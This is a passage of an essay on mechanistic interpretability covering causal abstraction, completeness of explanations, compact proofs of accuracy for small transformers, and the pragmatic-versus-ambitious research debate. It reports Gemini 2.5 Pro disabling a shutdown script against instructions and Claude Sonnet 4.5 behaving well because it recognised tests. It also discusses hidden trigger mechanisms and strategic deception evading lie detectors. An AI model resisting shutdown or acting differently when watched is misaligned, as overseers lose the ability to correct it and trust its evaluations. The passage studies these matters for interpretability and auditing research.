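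Two explanations can contradict each other only if they concern the same behaviour and the same contrast. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activity with activity from other inputs. The two experiments make different comparisons, so their results need not contradict each other.

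Méloux and colleagues list explanations of another XOR network that illustrate both outcomes. In one formula, one unit computes "not both", another computes "at least one", and the output is 1 when both units are on. In another formula, the same units compute "both" and "neither", and the output is 1 when both units are off. The two formulas differ only in swapping the labels "on" and "off", so they predict the same result for every intervention.

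Two other explanations in the list contradict each other. Both use the same formula and place "not both" in unit U, but one places "at least one" in unit V and the other in unit W. The layer has only these three units. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on (0, 0) but replaces the activity of U and V with their activity on (1, 0). The V account predicts an output of 1, because both conditions now hold. The W account predicts 0, because W still has its activity from (0, 0).

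We can work out the result of this double swap from the reported scores, even though they come from swapping one variable at a time. Running (1, 0) and copying in only W's activity from (0, 0) would produce the same state. The W account passed every single-variable swap, so the output must be 0 and the V account is wrong. The same argument with V and W exchanged shows that the W account is wrong too. Despite their perfect scores, neither account is a causal abstraction in the full sense, which also requires agreement when several variables change together.

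The circuit-first search used an even weaker test, because it checked interpretations only against activity that ordinary inputs produce. For one circuit, two of the listed interpretations differ only in the output they give when two particular units are both off. No input produces that state, but an experimenter could create it by copying each unit's activity from a different input. Weak tests therefore explain at least some of the huge totals, but stricter tests might still leave more than one explanation.

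Different circuits for the same behaviour can also be compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that models sometimes run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel, so two circuits may each be enough to produce the behaviour. But claiming that one of them is the whole mechanism implies that removing it would stop the behaviour, which is false if the other can take over. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the rival circuits it examines are not functionally interchangeable, so differences between circuits can matter even when each seems defensible.

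Craver and Kaplan's norm of completeness presumes that a phenomenon has one set of relevant factors once we specify the contrast to be explained. Accounts that differ only in labels or level of detail are consistent with this, since they describe the same factors. Parallel circuits are also consistent with it, because if both contribute to the behaviour, the mechanism includes both and an account of only one is incomplete. If two accounts contradict each other about the effect of an intervention, at least one is false, so passing the same earlier tests is not evidence that there are two mechanisms.

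The norm that an explanation should include "all and only" the relevant parts is harder to apply when two accounts agree about every intervention but divide the network into incompatible sets of parts. For example, two different sets of directions can span the same subspace. Each division has its own list of relevant parts, so researchers can still ask whether an explanation is complete, but they have to say which division they are using.

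## How complete an explanation must be for a given purpose

After stating the phenomenon, the contrast and the division into parts, a researcher still has to decide how much detail to add, which depends on what they want to claim. Changing one behaviour requires the least detail, predicting behaviour on new inputs requires more, and showing that a network contains no mechanism of a given kind requires the most.

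### Correcting, predicting and ruling out

In 2025 Anthropic tested its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour and found that the rate had dropped to zero. But the model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction $\mathbf v$ in the model's activity associated with recognising a test, and subtracted some of it from the activity $\mathbf h$:

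$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-\alpha\mathbf v.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Adding or subtracting a direction like this is called steering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the steered model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers needed a direction that controls the behaviour and some assurance that subtracting it had not simply damaged the model, but they did not need to know how the model recognises tests.

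An explanation used to correct a wrong fact in a model likewise needs to cover only the parts that control the answer. But a correction meant to hold however the question is worded also involves a prediction about new inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, cite a 2023 study in which edits to models stopped working when the experimenters rephrased the prompt.

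To predict a network's behaviour on new inputs, an explanation has to include whatever affects that behaviour and varies across those inputs. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that performed one task. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that these parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. An explanation can leave out how a network handles the format only if every prompt has the same one.

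Showing that a model lacks a mechanism is harder than showing that it has one. A researcher can show that a model has a mechanism for inserting security flaws into code by finding one such mechanism, but to show that it has none, the researcher has to rule out every part and combination of parts that could contain one, for every input the claim covers.

Suppose a network's output is

$$y(x)=g(x)+t(x),$$

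where researchers understand $g$ completely, and $t(x)$ is zero unless the input contains a particular sequence of five words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about $3\times10^{23}$ such sequences, so ordinary testing will almost certainly never include the right one. A circuit that computes only $g$ matches the network on every tested input. If the parts that compute $t$ stay inactive on those inputs, ablating them changes nothing, and neither does swapping in their activity from another tested input. The circuit is faithful, complete and minimal, with no residue.

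These perfect scores are correct, because the parts that compute $t$ don't help to explain what the network does on the tested inputs. So a circuit that is faithful on known inputs can't support a claim that something is absent from the network, because it leaves out the parts that the claim is about. In a comment on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), one reader argued more generally that to answer even one question about a model perfectly, one has to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer.

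Weaker evidence can come from planting mechanisms and seeing whether people find them. The DeepMind team describe an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who had not been told the goal tried to discover it. Suppose a search finds 80 per cent of planted mechanisms and never raises a false alarm, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model contains one. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

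$$\frac{0.1\times0.2}{0.1\times0.2+0.9\times1}\approx0.02.$$

This calculation assumes mechanisms that arise in ordinary training are as easy to find as planted ones. They may be harder to find, especially if they are of a kind nobody has thought to plant.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

The compact proofs that Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate above other methods can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed them on small networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each proof consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights.

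Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the amount of computation the program needs. Proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no computation, but it gives no information about the network. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high lower bound on accuracy with little computation. The effect of leaving out a detail can then be measured as a change in the bound or in the computation needed.

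The proofs also treat unexplained parts more strictly than an ordinary ablation, which replaces a part's activity with an average. The researchers instead use the value that would lower accuracy most, so the bound holds whatever those parts do on the inputs it covers.

### The network that picks the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP blocks, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

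There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The brute-force proof runs the network on all of them and uses no understanding of how the network works.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For example, the network must be right about 10, 40, 25, 7 if it is right whenever the 10 and the 25 are replaced by numbers already in the sequence, as in 10, 40, 10, 7 and 25, 40, 25, 7. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers. Gross and colleagues call the proof cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

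"Sub-cubic" proofs are shorter still because they avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Small numbers receive little attention, so one such proof groups all values of the third number that are well below the largest and assumes the worst case for what the head copies from them.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
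| Cubic | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the adjustment described below | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The adjustment in the last row deals with quantities that depend on each other. Suppose one part of the network adds 10 to a score when some number is large and 0 when it is small, while another part subtracts 10 or 0 in the same cases. The total is always 0. But a proof that uses the worst case for each part separately combines a small number in the first part with a large number in the second, and gets −10. Someone who knows that both parts depend on the same number can move their shared variation into one term and recover the true total. In the sub-cubic proof, this knowledge doubles the accuracy that Gross and colleagues can prove.

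Moving from the cubic to the sub-cubic proof cuts computation by a factor of 16 and lowers guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points. The networks are equally accurate in both cases, so a low bound doesn't show that an explanation is false. The bound may be low only because nobody has found a good way to use the explanation in a proof. Still, there is some evidence that bounds reflect how true an explanation is. Several proofs approximate the head's whole table of attention scores by one simple pattern, and proofs of the same length gave higher bounds for networks whose tables were closer to that pattern.

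Even the cubic proof wouldn't support a claim that a mechanism is absent, because such a claim needs a guarantee about every input it covers, not just a high average. The proof guarantees nothing about 4.7 per cent of the sequences, or roughly 790,000 of them, and if a mechanism responds to only one sequence, that sequence could easily be among those.

### How small errors accumulate

The strongest pattern in the table of attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next, so approximating the table by that pattern alone causes little error. But the table is the product of several smaller tables of weights, and Gross and colleagues tried approximating each of these separately to save computation. When they assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost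 nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extended the proof-based method to compare rival explanations of networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as rearrangements of five objects. Each explanation describes an idealised network. An input counts as proved if the idealised network scores the right answer highest, by a margin too large for the possible differences between its outputs and the real network's to overturn. On one example network, the paper's new explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 100 per cent, while an older explanation gave a bound of 0 per cent. The new explanation also gave informative bounds for most of the trained networks. Proofs can therefore sometimes help to choose between explanations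 that both seem plausible.

The other direction is to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could in principle build a proof from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that describes many layers with a single set of features. The proof carries a bound on the error from one layer to the next:

$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l.$$

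Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error at layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\delta_l$ is the error added there. If every layer could double a difference and added an error of 0.01, the bound after 20 layers would be about 10,500, even if the real errors mostly cancelled.

For this reason the proof gives a useful bound for single MLP layers but not for a whole model. Part of the new error in an MLP layer arises when several features affect the same neuron. Shorter proofs are possible when features interact less. In ordinary crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the most influential feature accounted on average for 30 per cent of the total influence on a neuron. Training with a penalty for such overlaps raised this share to 60 per cent, and the crosscoders reconstructed the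 model's activity almost as accurately.

### The dispute over complete and partial understanding

How much these difficulties matter depends on what interpretability research is for. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, thinks researchers should aim to understand networks fully. Gao compares using partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer. Full understanding, in this comparison, is like using a debugger. Gao also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones.

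Gao's main evidence is progress on circuits. The indirect object circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, whereas the sparse networks that Gao and colleagues trained perform tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But Gao only guesses that the techniques will extend to existing networks, which were not trained to be easy to interpret. Gao also concedes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests devised so far. Gao sees this as a reason to demand more rigour, but it also shows how far away full understanding is.

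The DeepMind team gave up near-complete reverse engineering as their main goal. They now choose a practical task that stands in for a safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and judge a method by its results on the task. One reason was their 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, in which they measured progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct a network's activity, but could not say what a given improvement meant. They learned more from practical tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built from a few learned features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were more useful for discovering things that nobody was looking for, such as whether a model recognises a person's name. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, adds that simple steering worked better than more complex methods in the Sonnet 4.5 case.

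The team could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This is good evidence about why the model resisted in that setting, but it doesn't show that the model would never resist shutdown for another reason.

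Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practical task carries over to the real goal only if a method can't pass the task for the wrong reason. The DeepMind team give an example of this danger themselves. A lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly plans to lie would do well on an easy test but miss strategic deception. The DeepMind team recommend checking regularly whether a task still tracks the real goal. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state in advance which assumption the success depends on, so they know when to expect failure.

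Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that large networks can be explained mechanistically. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, so could a much smaller model. A shorter account also tends to leave out unusual cases, where many risks lie. They add that the field's record is poor. For example, maps meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a network barely changed when researchers replaced some of its layers with random values. They prefer to study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules.

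The argument from size, like Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compressibility, does little to rule out a short account of one behaviour. A reader can also look up details as needed without holding the whole model in mind. Williams and colleagues reject the related charge that mechanistic research is reductionist, because mechanisms exist at many levels and the higher ones are no less real. Anthropic steered a pattern spread over many neurons, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers criticism of the field's record with two examples: a method for analysing image classifiers led to a better classifier in 2013, and the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, improved the design of later language models. Both are improvements in performance and don't show that anyone can explain a whole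 model.

The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, and it counts most against claims that a model lacks some mechanism. A method that explains 99 per cent of a model's behaviour may be very useful for correcting common errors but almost useless for showing that the model has no dangerous hidden mechanism. Gao's opponents can therefore be right that partial methods are more productive today and still have no substitute for the fuller understanding needed to rule out such a mechanism.

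Publications in 2026 have not settled the dispute. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that the dispute persists because the field has not agreed on what would count as success. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include the pragmatic and ambitious approaches among six research orientations, and list as an open problem when mechanistic understanding is necessary. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a further aim, a mathematical theory of how networks learn that deliberately leaves out detail about individual networks. The paper expects this theory to support mechanistic research, not replace it.

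### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the kind of causal question they answer, using a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activity in some layer predicts whether the model will refuse, information about refusal is present there, but the model may not use it. If changing that activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity affects refusal on the prompts tested. Other activity may also affect refusal, and the same change may not work on new prompts designed to get around refusal. The highest level concerns what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered.

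They regard claims at this highest level as largely unverifiable without additional supervision. That seems too strict for simple changes to a network's components, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one component altered and everything else computed as before. Verification becomes difficult when the change is described in terms of a concept, as in "if the model had believed the request was harmless", because the experimenter then has to know which change in activity corresponds to that belief.

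Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often they went beyond the evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the experiments justified. The count depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so it doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong.

They also argue that how precisely researchers must identify a network's features depends on the task. Sorting activity into two classes requires only the right overall space, so two dictionaries with different features can do equally well. Steering may require the smaller subspace for a group of related concepts. Editing a single fact requires the individual features, so disagreement between dictionaries may matter for editing even when it is harmless for classification.

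An experiment can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues note that temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but that the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption partly reflects the effect of the silencing on other regions. To show how parts work together, researchers may have to disable several. In mice preparing a movement, activity in a motor area recovered after experimenters briefly silenced it on one side of the brain, but not after they silenced it on both, which suggests that each side can restore the other.

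| Claim about a network | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Information is present in a part | The part's activity predicts it on new examples |
| The part affects a behaviour | Changing the part changes the behaviour on stated inputs |
| The part does a particular job | Changes whose results would differ if it did another job |
| These parts are the whole mechanism | Joint removals, and tests of parts outside the list |
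| The explanation holds for new inputs | Tests on inputs that differ in ways that could matter |
| No mechanism of some kind exists | A limit on what every unexplained part could do, for every input covered |

### What to state when reporting an explanation

Readers need to be told what an explanation covers before they can judge whether it supports a claim. The entries below use Gross and colleagues' account of the number-picking networks as an example.

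- Phenomenon: the behaviour to be explained. Here, the network outputs the largest of four numbers.
- Contrast: the alternative. Here, the largest number rather than any other number from 0 to 63.
- Inputs: the range over which the explanation is supposed to hold. Here, all 16.8 million sequences, each equally likely.
- Parts: the units and what each does. Here, one set of weights in the attention head favours larger numbers, and another copies the number attended to.
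- Omissions: what the explanation leaves out, and whether because it is irrelevant, too small to matter for the purpose, or unknown. Here, the effect of position on attention is negligible, while the details of how the weights carry out the copying remain a gap.
- Tests: which ones the explanation passed and failed, including what replaced any removed activity. Here, the cubic proof guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy, but attempts to approximate each table of weights separately gave useless bounds.
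- Residue: what remains unexplained, and on which inputs. Here, 4.6 percentage points separate the true accuracy from the cubic bound.
- Rivals: other explanations that the authors considered, and what counts against them. Here, the head might have chosen numbers by their position, but setting the effect of position on attention to zero left accuracy almost unchanged.
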